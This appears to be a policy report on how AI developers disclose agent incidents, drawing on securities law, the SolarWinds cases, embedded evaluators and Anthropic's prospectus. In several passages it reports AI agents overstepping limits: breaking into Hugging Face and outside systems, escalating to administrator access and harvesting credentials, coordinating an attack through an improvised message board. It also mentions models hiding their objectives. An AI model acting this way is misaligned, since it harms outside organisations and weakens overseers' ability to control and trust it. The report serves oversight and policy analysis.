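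The results suggest that a table of agent incidents would put more pressure on developers than an essay about their safety culture. But mine inspectors write the citations, whereas developers mostly find and count their own agents' incidents. Suppose one developer's agents cause 50 incidents in a year and it finds 40, while another's cause 100 and it finds 10. If both report honestly, the second developer will look safer because it reports a quarter as many incidents, even though its agents caused twice as many.

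A rule could make this worse. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* cites an old argument from economics that some sellers will stop testing if they must disclose bad results. The rule would therefore have to make developers report how much they searched for problems as well as what they found, much as the mining study divided citations by hours of inspection. Anthropic did something like this in July 2026, when it reported the number of test runs it had searched along with the incidents it had found.

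Incident rates can mislead too. A developer with ten incidents in 100,000 tasks has a rate of one in 10,000. If its agents also look up 900,000 weather forecasts without incident, the rate falls to one in 100,000, even though the original tasks are no safer. Like the surgeons, a developer could also lower its rate by turning away difficult work, such as running a hospital's computer systems, and leaving it to a less careful competitor. Comparing agents that do similar work with similar permissions would reduce both problems, though no adjustment will capture everything a developer knows about its customers.

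Other developers may be the most useful readers of safety disclosures. The plant managers in Tomar's study learned from comparing themselves with competitors, and AI engineers could do the same if every developer counted incidents the same way. There are far fewer leading AI developers than industrial plants, so each would have fewer companies to compare itself with, but customers and reporters would also more easily notice a developer that ranked last.

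Even if AI companies responded to disclosure as mining companies did, the effect might be too small to detect. A 10% reduction would turn four serious incidents a year into 3.6, and no one could distinguish that from chance. Researchers could measure the effect on mines because inspectors issue thousands of citations a year, mostly for hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. A rule that covered only serious agent incidents would give researchers too few cases to measure a similar effect.

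## What keeps disclosures specific and honest?

Developers mostly count their own agents' incidents, so the reliability of an incident table depends on their incentives to fill it in truthfully. Listed companies face investors who can sue, a regulator that can question and fine them, auditors, and employees who may report wrongdoing. Lawsuits and fines deter false statements reasonably well, but they do less to make companies write anything specific and can even discourage it.

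### Silence, half-truths and forecasts

After *Macquarie*, investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a half-truth but not over silence. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents only that he had dessert, which is a half-truth. Telling them nothing would be a "pure omission". The Court left open whether other parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes, cover silence.

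A company has a reason to write as little as possible, because investors can challenge its statements as misleading. Suppose a developer knows of 12 agent incidents. Investors have no statement to challenge if it publishes nothing about them, but if it writes that it found "several minor incidents", they can argue that "several" and "minor" were misleading.

Companies have more protection when they write about the future. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company identified it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the result. Investors also lose if they cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. This "safe harbor" does not cover initial public offerings, statements about the present or cases brought by the SEC. It could protect a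 listed developer's forecast that its incident rate will halve next year, but not its claim that its agents cannot send money without approval.

The safe harbor requires "meaningful" warnings, and courts have held that boilerplate doesn't qualify, so the rule should encourage companies to be specific. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found some evidence that it did. Before 2005, when disclosing risk factors in annual reports was voluntary, companies at higher risk of lawsuits disclosed more of them, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably. After the SEC made the section mandatory, the gap closed as companies at lower risk improved their disclosures.

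### Warnings about things that have already happened

A warning can mislead if it presents a past event as only a possibility. In March 2018, according to investors who later sued, Google found that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google fixed the flaw but did not disclose it. In its next two quarterly reports, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court allowed the investors' main claims to proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

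The same court went further in a case against Facebook. The company's 2016 annual report warned that other parties could misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so, but the harm to its business came only after press reports in 2018. In 2023 a divided panel held that the warning could still mislead, because the misuse itself was no longer hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and dismissed it two weeks later without deciding the question, so courts elsewhere in the country may take a different view.

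If a listed developer's agent had already accessed a system without authorization, these cases would make it risky for the developer to write that "our agents may access systems without authorization". Its lawyers could fix this by writing "our agents have accessed, and may again access, systems without authorization". That sentence would be true, but a reader still could not tell whether it referred to one harmless error or a break-in at a hospital.

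### The SolarWinds settlements

The SEC applied similar reasoning to four technology companies affected by one of the largest known hacking campaigns. Attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program, and used it to enter some customers' systems. On October 22, 2024, the four companies settled charges that they had misled investors about the campaign. They paid nearly $7 million in total without admitting or denying the findings, as Miller Nash's *Cybersecurity Transparency Under Fire* reports.

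| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC said it left out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyber risks were hypothetical | Two intrusions it knew about | $4 million |
| Avaya | The intruder had accessed a "limited number" of emails | At least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | A generic warning about intrusions | The intrusion it had suffered | $995,000 |
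| Mimecast | Some details of the attack | What code the intruder took, and how many encrypted credentials it reached | $990,000 |

The SEC accused all four companies of negligence, not deliberate deception. It charged Unisys and Check Point over generic or hypothetical warnings, and Avaya and Mimecast over details missing from otherwise specific disclosures, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. It also charged Unisys over its internal procedures for deciding what to disclose.

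The SEC defended the cases by saying that companies that play down an attack "further victimize their shareholders" (Password Protected's *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures*, 2024). It considered the intrusions material partly because all four companies sold information technology to large customers, who might leave after a breach (Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures*). The same argument would apply to a company that sells AI agents.

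Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the SEC of making rules through enforcement and of relying on undisclosed details that were immaterial, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*. The penalties give their criticism some support. Avaya and Mimecast had told investors about the attack and Check Point had not, yet the three paid almost the same amount. A lawyer comparing the penalties would see little reward for disclosing only some of the details.

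### What survived in the case against SolarWinds

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York decided which claims could go ahead, assuming the SEC's allegations were true. He allowed the fraud claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described password and access controls that the SEC alleged were much weaker in practice. He also allowed a related claim because Brown had allegedly promoted the statement as well as made it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*.

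The judge dismissed the rest. He classed the company's other public claims about its security as "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. He found that its 8-Ks about the attack were not misleading and that the law on internal accounting controls does not cover cybersecurity. He also accepted its risk factors, although the company had not revised them after two earlier incidents at customers.

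The ruling shows how liability can discourage detail. SolarWinds faced potential liability for checkable claims on one page, but not for its vaguer boasts. Similarly, a developer that says "a person approves every payment above $500" is making a claim that could be proved false, which isn't true of "we take agent safety very seriously." A cautious company will prefer the vague statement if it has the choice, so a rule has to explicitly require checkable facts.

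On July 2, 2025, the SEC and the defendants told the court they had agreed to settle in principle. On November 20, the SEC instead dropped the case permanently. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC explained only that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the agreement to end the case does not explain what had changed since July. The commission itself had changed since 2024, with Atkins as its new chair and Peirce and Uyeda now two of its four members. SolarWinds called the outcome a vindication and said it should ease security officers' fears about a chilling effect on disclosure, according to Particle News' *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case Over Sunburst Disclosures*.

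Whether these cases improved other companies' filings is hard to tell. Reports under Item 1.05 were already improving after the SEC staff's guidance of May 2024, so the settlements cannot have started that improvement. They probably did teach companies to stop describing known intrusions as hypothetical. The dissenters' worry about vagueness is plausible, since "we have experienced incidents and may experience more" satisfies the lawyers and takes almost no effort to write. Companies also have little reason to invest in better disclosure when enforcement policy can reverse within 13 months.

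### Letters from the regulator

The SEC can also ask for detail without accusing anyone of fraud. By law, its staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If a passage is unclear or too general, they write to the company, which must answer and may have to change the text. The SEC publishes the letters after the review, so competitors can read them.

Many companies evidently respond to SEC comment letters sent to others. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied companies that had received no letter themselves. These companies changed their risk factor disclosures more the following year if the SEC had questioned those of their industry's leader, a close rival or many of their peers. They also wrote more about their own circumstances. Events affecting a whole industry could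 explain why companies revised their warnings at the same time, but they don't easily explain why the warnings became more specific after SEC staff had criticized another company's for being generic.

The letters about Item 1.05 had mixed results. Companies quickly stopped using the item for incidents they had not judged material, but when the staff asked V.F. Corporation to describe all material impacts, the company's reply added none. With a letter, the staff can more easily get a company to change its wording than to disclose facts it doesn't want to publish, because they see only what the company shows them.

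Because there are so few leading AI developers, one published letter could influence all of them. Whoever writes it would need to understand agents well enough to notice, for example, that a company has described how it monitors customers' agents but left out the agents it runs internally. An accountant without that knowledge could spot a generic risk factor but not this kind of omission.

### How auditors compare with embedded evaluators

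An auditor checks a company's accounts against its records. The company pays the fee, but a committee of its board hires the auditor. The law bars auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and from selling those companies most kinds of consulting. A separate regulator inspects audit firms. The company cannot edit the auditor's opinion. If the company withholds records, the auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion, which a listed company needs. If it dismisses the auditor, it must report the change on Form 8-K and disclose any disagreements.

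The closest equivalents at AI companies are "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

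| | Auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The annual accounts | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior |
| Time | Every year | Eleven weeks | Six weeks |
| Who pays | The company | Donors, with free use of Anthropic's models | Donors, with computing paid for by OpenAI |
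| What it publishes | An opinion in a standard form | Its own report | Its own report, with no results on internal-only models |
| What the company can remove | Nothing | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |

The Anthropic column describes METR's first published assessment under this kind of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data between August 12 and October 29. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers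 move faster. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

Auditors also publish their opinions without their working papers. Readers accept these opinions because they know which accounting standards the auditor applied and that the law punishes careless audits, whereas METR's readers have to rely on its reputation. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they do not make structured, standardized claims about safety. That is true of claims such as "catastrophic risk is low", but less so of facts about agents. An outsider with access to the logs could check how many incidents a developer recorded, or whether its agents need approval to spend money, without settling any deep question about risk.

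Even with these limits, the evaluators have found things that readers of the companies' own reports could not. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public sentence was consistent with that estimate but omitted how close it was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considered it plausible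 that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and rules on requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because OpenAI's agents did their damage in the Hugging Face case during internal testing. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

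Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of another safety group objected that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and may speak freely only with pre-approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This access matters because, when OpenAI's staff missed warnings in June 2026,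 an evaluator who could read the on-call team's discussion might have questioned the advice to let the test continue.

### Paying the evaluator

METR has not accepted payment from leading developers for running evaluations, according to its head, Elizabeth Barnes, and it turns down donations from their employees. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but 38% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by developers' employees, 32% from Anthropic's and 6% from OpenAI's (Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*). These donations were unrestricted, but an evaluator funded this way might still worry that a harsh report on Anthropic would lose it nearly a third of its income. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that evaluators, AI companies and effective altruist charities share so many staff and funders that few evaluators are really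 independent.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for similar work but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that view. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and spot-checked their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in funding.

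An evaluator that takes no money still depends on the company for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify some of its staff under the rules for accountants. Both companies choose their evaluators, and both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Dependence on access seems a greater threat to independence than the donations, because METR can find another donor but can't get access to Anthropic from anyone else.

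### Employees who report problems

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has concealed an incident. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Employees were more likely to come forward in industries where the law let them share in the money the government recovered.

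The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Since 2010, the SEC has also paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and it prohibits agreements that stop people from contacting the agency. These protections depend on a possible violation of securities law, so an engineer who reveals that an agent broke into another company's server may not be protected if the incident was immaterial to investors. Secrecy agreements can make speaking out riskier. Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company.

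### What a rule for agents would have to create

Investors can sue a listed developer, which Anthropic became on November 19, 2026, and the SEC can review its disclosures, but its financial auditor does not check whether its statements about its agents are true. A private developer can be liable for fraud or for deceiving consumers, but no one at the SEC regularly reads its safety reports and asks what they leave out. Some AI laws now penalize false statements about safety, which does more to prevent false claims than omissions.

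The simplest way to prevent silence is to require developers to answer even when they have nothing to report. If every developer had to state how many agent incidents it found during the year, a developer that knew of 12 would have to write "12" or give a number it knew to be false. The rule would also need to penalize missing reports. And it would need to protect a developer that gives an honest early count and promptly corrects it, because otherwise lawyers would replace the number with a vague word like "several".

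Checking the number is harder. A regulator with technical staff could question a report and publish the exchange, as the SEC does, but someone also has to compare the report with the developer's logs. Evaluators currently do this kind of work at developers' invitation. A rule could give evaluators a right to see the relevant records and to publish whether the number matched, with redactions limited to details such as trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws. It could also have a public body assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers. Whistleblower protection would have to cover contractors and employees of private developers, and apply to any breach of the agent rule, even one investors wouldn't care about.

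## Would investor filings bring agent incidents to light?

Lawmakers could add agent incidents to the filings that listed companies already make, instead of creating a new report for agents. Those filings are subject to certification, SEC review and the threat of lawsuits. But companies have rarely used them to report AI incidents of any kind. A study published in October 2026 traced 307 such incidents and found that companies had specifically disclosed four. Anthropic described its models' break-ins in the prospectus for its share sale, but it had already reported them on its website.

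### Four disclosures for 307 incidents

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI systems that draws on news coverage. The database listed 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and July 2026. Chincholikar and Chawla could match 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the matched company's 8-Ks, 10-Qs and 10-Ks from the 12 months after each incident and classified the most specific passage they found.

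Suppose a company's self-driving car hits a cyclist. If the company describes the crash in a filing, that is a specific disclosure. If it mentions only a resulting lawsuit or investigation, it has disclosed a legal consequence. A warning that self-driving cars could injure people is generic, though it matches both the technology and the harm. A warning that rivals may build better self-driving cars matches only the technology.

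| Most specific passage found within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Describes only a legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Generic, matches both the technology and the harm | 84 | 27.4% |
| Generic, matches only one of them | 194 | 63.2% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Two of the seven specific disclosures came from Zillow and General Motors. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise, its self-driving taxi company, which had suspended operations. The other five disclosures concerned another Cruise incident, General Motors' OnStar Smart Driver program, two matters at Meta and one at Tesla. Companies disclosed most of these because of lawsuits or investigations.

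This roughly fits the materiality test, since companies reported incidents whose costs had fallen on them. The legal part of the pattern comes partly from the method, because disclosing a lawsuit over an incident counted as disclosing the incident. The incidents missing from the filings are more informative. The filings contained nothing specific about any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or any of the 57 in which generative AI made an error. Alphabet had the most incidents of any company (86, including some at its self-driving company Waymo) and disclosed none of them, even through a legal consequence.

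Companies may disclose severe incidents more often than minor ones, but there were too few disclosures to tell. Companies disclosed two of the 42 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla classed as severe (4.8%) and four of the 215 classed as limited (1.9%). The study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if companies had disclosed about 13% of the severe incidents.

None of the seven disclosures involved the 58 incidents in which the company had developed the system but someone else had deployed it. Many agent incidents will be of this kind, because developers sell models that other businesses run. But this is weak evidence that developers disclose less than deployers. If the seven disclosures had been distributed at random among the 307 incidents, there would have been about a 23% chance that none involved those 58.

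### How reliable is the count?

The main result, that most incidents are missing from the filings, holds up well. Chincholikar and Chawla randomly chose 40 incidents for which their searches had found no disclosure, read every relevant filing in full, and found nothing the searches had missed. A sample of 40 cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%, but even that rate would add only about 22 disclosures, and more than nine in ten incidents would still be missing.

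The categories are less certain than the total. A second person independently classified 68 of the incidents and agreed on 85% of them, but disagreed about all three in the "legal consequence" row. The number of disclosed incidents is between five and seven, depending on how one classifies those three.

Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for more than three-quarters of the incidents, so their habits could dominate the average. Leaving out the five companies with the most incidents raises the disclosed share only to four of the remaining 53 incidents, or 7.5%. Three disclosures appeared within six months and four more within 12, so most took longer than six months. Extending the search to two years found no others.

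The study does not show that any company broke a rule or that any of the incidents was material. Most of the harms were limited, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents. In 22 cases, the company had only hosted someone else's content or appeared in the record with no evident role. Companies may also have discussed incidents on earnings calls or their own websites, which the study did not cover.

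A bigger problem is that every incident in the database was already public. Investors who have read about a crash in the newspaper learn little from a 10-K that repeats it, so it may not be material. The study therefore measured how often companies repeat known incidents, not how often they reveal unknown ones. They could reveal unknown incidents more often, because the information is new to investors, or less often, because they can keep the incidents quiet. To measure that rate, researchers would need a list of incidents from inside companies, such as the ones Anthropic found in its own test records.

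The sample also contains few incidents like those of July 2026. It excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private, and it covers many kinds of AI, from recommendation systems to facial recognition. Self-driving cars, probably the closest thing in it to an agent acting without approval, accounted for two of the seven disclosures.

### More warnings about AI

Companies now write much more about AI, but they seldom describe what went wrong with it. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for AI-related words. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024, but the 2024 average was only 2.7 different sentences per company.

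Of all companies, 26% mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of them may face real danger from other people's AI, such as more convincing fraud. Others probably listed AI as a matter of routine, as companies do with other risks.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also closely read the AI passages in 50 companies' reports, including those of ten of the largest technology companies. The most common subjects were legal risks (such as new regulation) and competition. The large technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risks and eight on risks to society, which they often blamed on other people misusing their products. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or the risks of several agents interacting. The sample was small, and the reports covered 2024, when agents were much less capable. But a year and a half later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents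 coordinated an attack, a danger none of these companies had warned investors about.

The AI news that companies report on Form 8-K has mostly been good. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships, licenses and financial results. Of the 7,440 filings with enough readable text, a small language model classified two-thirds as positive in tone and only 18% as negative. A negative filing might report poor sales rather than an incident.

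The largest companies filed less than 1% of the 8-Ks in this collection. Amazon filed 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet nine. Few events are material to companies of that size. Yet Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon account for 218 of the 307 incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's study.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic gave investors far more detail when it prepared to sell shares. Its prospectus, filed publicly on October 26, 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section is more than six times as long as the average one in a large company's annual report.

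According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that four of the company's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Companies omitted this kind of detail for nearly all the incidents in the study.

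Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The company's September finding that the models had been reckless in pursuing those tasks is also relevant to investors. A business has reason to worry about hiring an agent that will break into a stranger's server to finish a job, whatever the agent's goals are.

Elsewhere the wording is less specific. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This wording acknowledges that circumvention has already happened, which avoids the mistake that led to the lawsuits against Alphabet and Facebook, but it omits how often.

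Some of the warnings concern agents that Anthropic uses itself. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce weaknesses into its systems and future models. It also warned that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure. Readers learn that Anthropic gives its agents important internal work, but to judge the danger they would need further facts, such as which code changes an agent can make without a person's approval.

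Mills called the prospectus unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both views are reasonable. The prospectus is candid compared with the filings of ordinary companies, which don't warn investors that their technology might threaten humanity. But it is milder than the public statements of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It attributes the idea to "concerns" raised by people inside and outside the company, whereas Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

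The prospectus came too late to bring the break-ins to light. Anthropic confidentially sent the SEC a first draft on June 1 and announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026). At least two of the four incidents had already happened, but the draft cannot have described them because the company had not yet found them. Investors could first read the prospectus in late October, when the news was between seven weeks and three months old.

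Even if Anthropic's shares had been trading that summer, the company might not have had to report any sooner, because Item 1.05 does not cover attacks by a company's agents on someone else's systems. The news would next have been due in a quarterly report in August, and only if Anthropic judged that its risks had materially changed.

A prospectus is also more likely than most filings to reveal agent incidents, because the company is asking the public for money, the 1933 Act makes it liable for omitting required facts, and reporters read it closely. Later filings get less attention, and the SEC's May 2026 proposal would let Anthropic leave risk factors out of its annual reports for years.

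### A proposed AI item on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues proposed in October 2025 to fill these gaps with rules modeled on the SEC's cyber rule. The first step would be SEC guidance on how existing rules apply to AI. It would give examples of AI incidents that could be material, such as widespread model failures, major outages and important changes to safety guardrails. It would also suggest signs that should make a company consider filing an 8-K, such as a lender's AI system suddenly approving far more loans than usual. Such a sign would alert the people who decide whether the event is material, without settling the question.

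They would then add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K. A company would have to report when an AI system's failure, or a change to the system, meaningfully affected "operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". A new section of the annual report would cover how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and which outside suppliers it depends on. Standard digital tags would let readers compare companies by computer.

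Finally, the SEC would keep bringing cases against companies that mislead investors about AI, and large companies would find it harder to stay private. The government would count each investor behind a special purpose vehicle separately, exclude fewer employees from the shareholder count, and make companies register after raising a set amount privately. The suggested lifetime limit is $1 billion or 250 shareholders.

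An 8-K item for AI incidents would give companies an obvious place to report them. In the 8-Ks that Strauss and colleagues collected, companies mostly put news of AI's effects under the voluntary Item 8.01, where it is hard to find. But the examples that Strauss and colleagues give for the new item all involve trouble for the company's own business or customers, so incidents like those of 2026 fit it less well.

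| Event | Effect on the company's business | Would the new item require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| A lender's model misprices its loans | Losses on the loans | Yes, if material |
| A company loses access to another company's model | Its product may stop working | Yes, if material |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Products keep running, but the company may have broken the law | Arguable |
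| OpenAI's staff find agents using an improvised message board | None known at the time | No |
| An Anthropic model breaks into outside systems in January | None until the company finds out in August | Not before August |

The word "compliance" could bring some agent incidents under the item, because breaking into a computer can be a crime. A developer could still argue that the event had not yet affected its compliance because nobody had charged it with anything. The SEC could prevent that argument if it added unauthorized access by an agent to its list of examples.

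### Is business impact the right trigger?

The SEC exists to protect investors, so a critic could object that this proposal would protect the public only when its interests match those of investors. Strauss and colleagues concede that no disclosure system will fix every AI risk. They defend using business impact as the trigger for disclosure because legislators, courts and investors already understand it, while rules based on a model's capabilities depend on arbitrary technical thresholds. They also expect pressure from investors to make companies more careful, which would benefit the public too.

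The mine-safety rule supports part of this defense. Its disclosures were meant for investors, but miners also benefited because injuries fell. However, mine owners have to publish their violations whether or not they are material. If they had reported only those that could move the share price, they would have left out many of the records behind the drop in injuries. Similarly, a test based on business impact would exclude most agent incidents that harm outsiders without costing the developer much.

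A rule could also require disclosure of specific events, regardless of business impact or technical capability. Companies must file an 8-K for a bankruptcy or an imminent danger order at a mine, whether or not investors would care. The same could apply when an agent enters someone else's system without permission. The company would not have to judge how capable the model is or what the incident will cost. The SEC might struggle to justify such a requirement as investor protection, but Congress could order it by statute, as it did for mines.

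Strauss and colleagues partly address this by endorsing the view that companies should treat more information as material than they do now. Guidance could encourage that, but the Supreme Court defined materiality, so the SEC cannot lower the threshold by publishing examples.

### Developers that do not file

An SEC rule would also miss incidents at private companies unless the government changed who must file. In the incident study, Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents to US-listed companies but excluded 243 because they involved private companies. Another 26 involved companies listed only abroad.

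Outsiders can learn a little about a private developer from other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, none of them filed by Anthropic. But a listed customer or investor knows only what the developer tells it. If an agent breaks into a listed company and the company notices, it may have to report the attack under Item 1.05, even though the developer does not have to.

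Strauss and colleagues reply that large private developers should have to register. Their suggested $1 billion threshold would easily have covered the best-known ones, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised more than $50 billion in venture capital in 2025. Anthropic's listing has since weakened the objection without any change in the law. But waiting for developers to list has a drawback, because Anthropic was still private when its models broke into other systems and when it decided what to tell the public.

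Congress would have to change the 2,000-holder threshold, because it set that number by statute. Even then, the reform would leave out small start-ups and foreign developers that raise no money in the United States. A start-up with ten employees can give an agent access to thousands of customers' email accounts long before it has raised $1 billion. A rule written for AI developers could cover that start-up based on what its agents do, regardless of how it finances itself.

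### An SEC that wants fewer requirements

The SEC would have to adopt the proposal, but the current commission is mostly trying to shorten filings. Its chair, Paul Atkins, wants companies to disclose what is material. Strauss and colleagues argue that information about AI ought to qualify under that principle, because AI companies produced about 80% of the stock market's gains in 2025 up to October. They also suggest that if the SEC agrees to President Trump's proposal that companies report twice a year instead of every quarter, it could ask for more reports of important events in return.

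This is a good argument for telling investors more about AI as a business. It is less persuasive for agent incidents, because the AI news that moves share prices is mostly about deals, chips and sales. Even if the SEC accepted the argument in full, it could require more disclosure about data-center contracts without requiring companies to report that an agent broke into someone else's server.

Guidance is the easiest part of the proposal to adopt because it does not need a new rule. It would probably have some effect. Earlier studies cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance on it, though researchers disagree about whether the disclosures improved. But guidance on AI could take a long time to lead to a duty to report incidents. The SEC published its first cyber guidance in 2011 and did not adopt Item 1.05, which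 requires companies to disclose material cyber incidents, until 2023.

Strauss and colleagues also counted on enforcement, which they credited with much of the cyber rule's success. A month after their brief appeared, the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds. Investors can still sue. According to the brief, they filed seven securities class actions over misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. But after *Macquarie*, such suits pose little threat to a developer that stays silent.

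## What must AI developers already disclose by law?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority, whether or not investors would care about them. The laws define these incidents mostly by deaths, injuries and very large losses, which excludes much of what has gone wrong with agents. A California official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. None of the laws requires developers to publish how autonomously their agents act or what permissions they have.

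### The laws in California, New York and the EU

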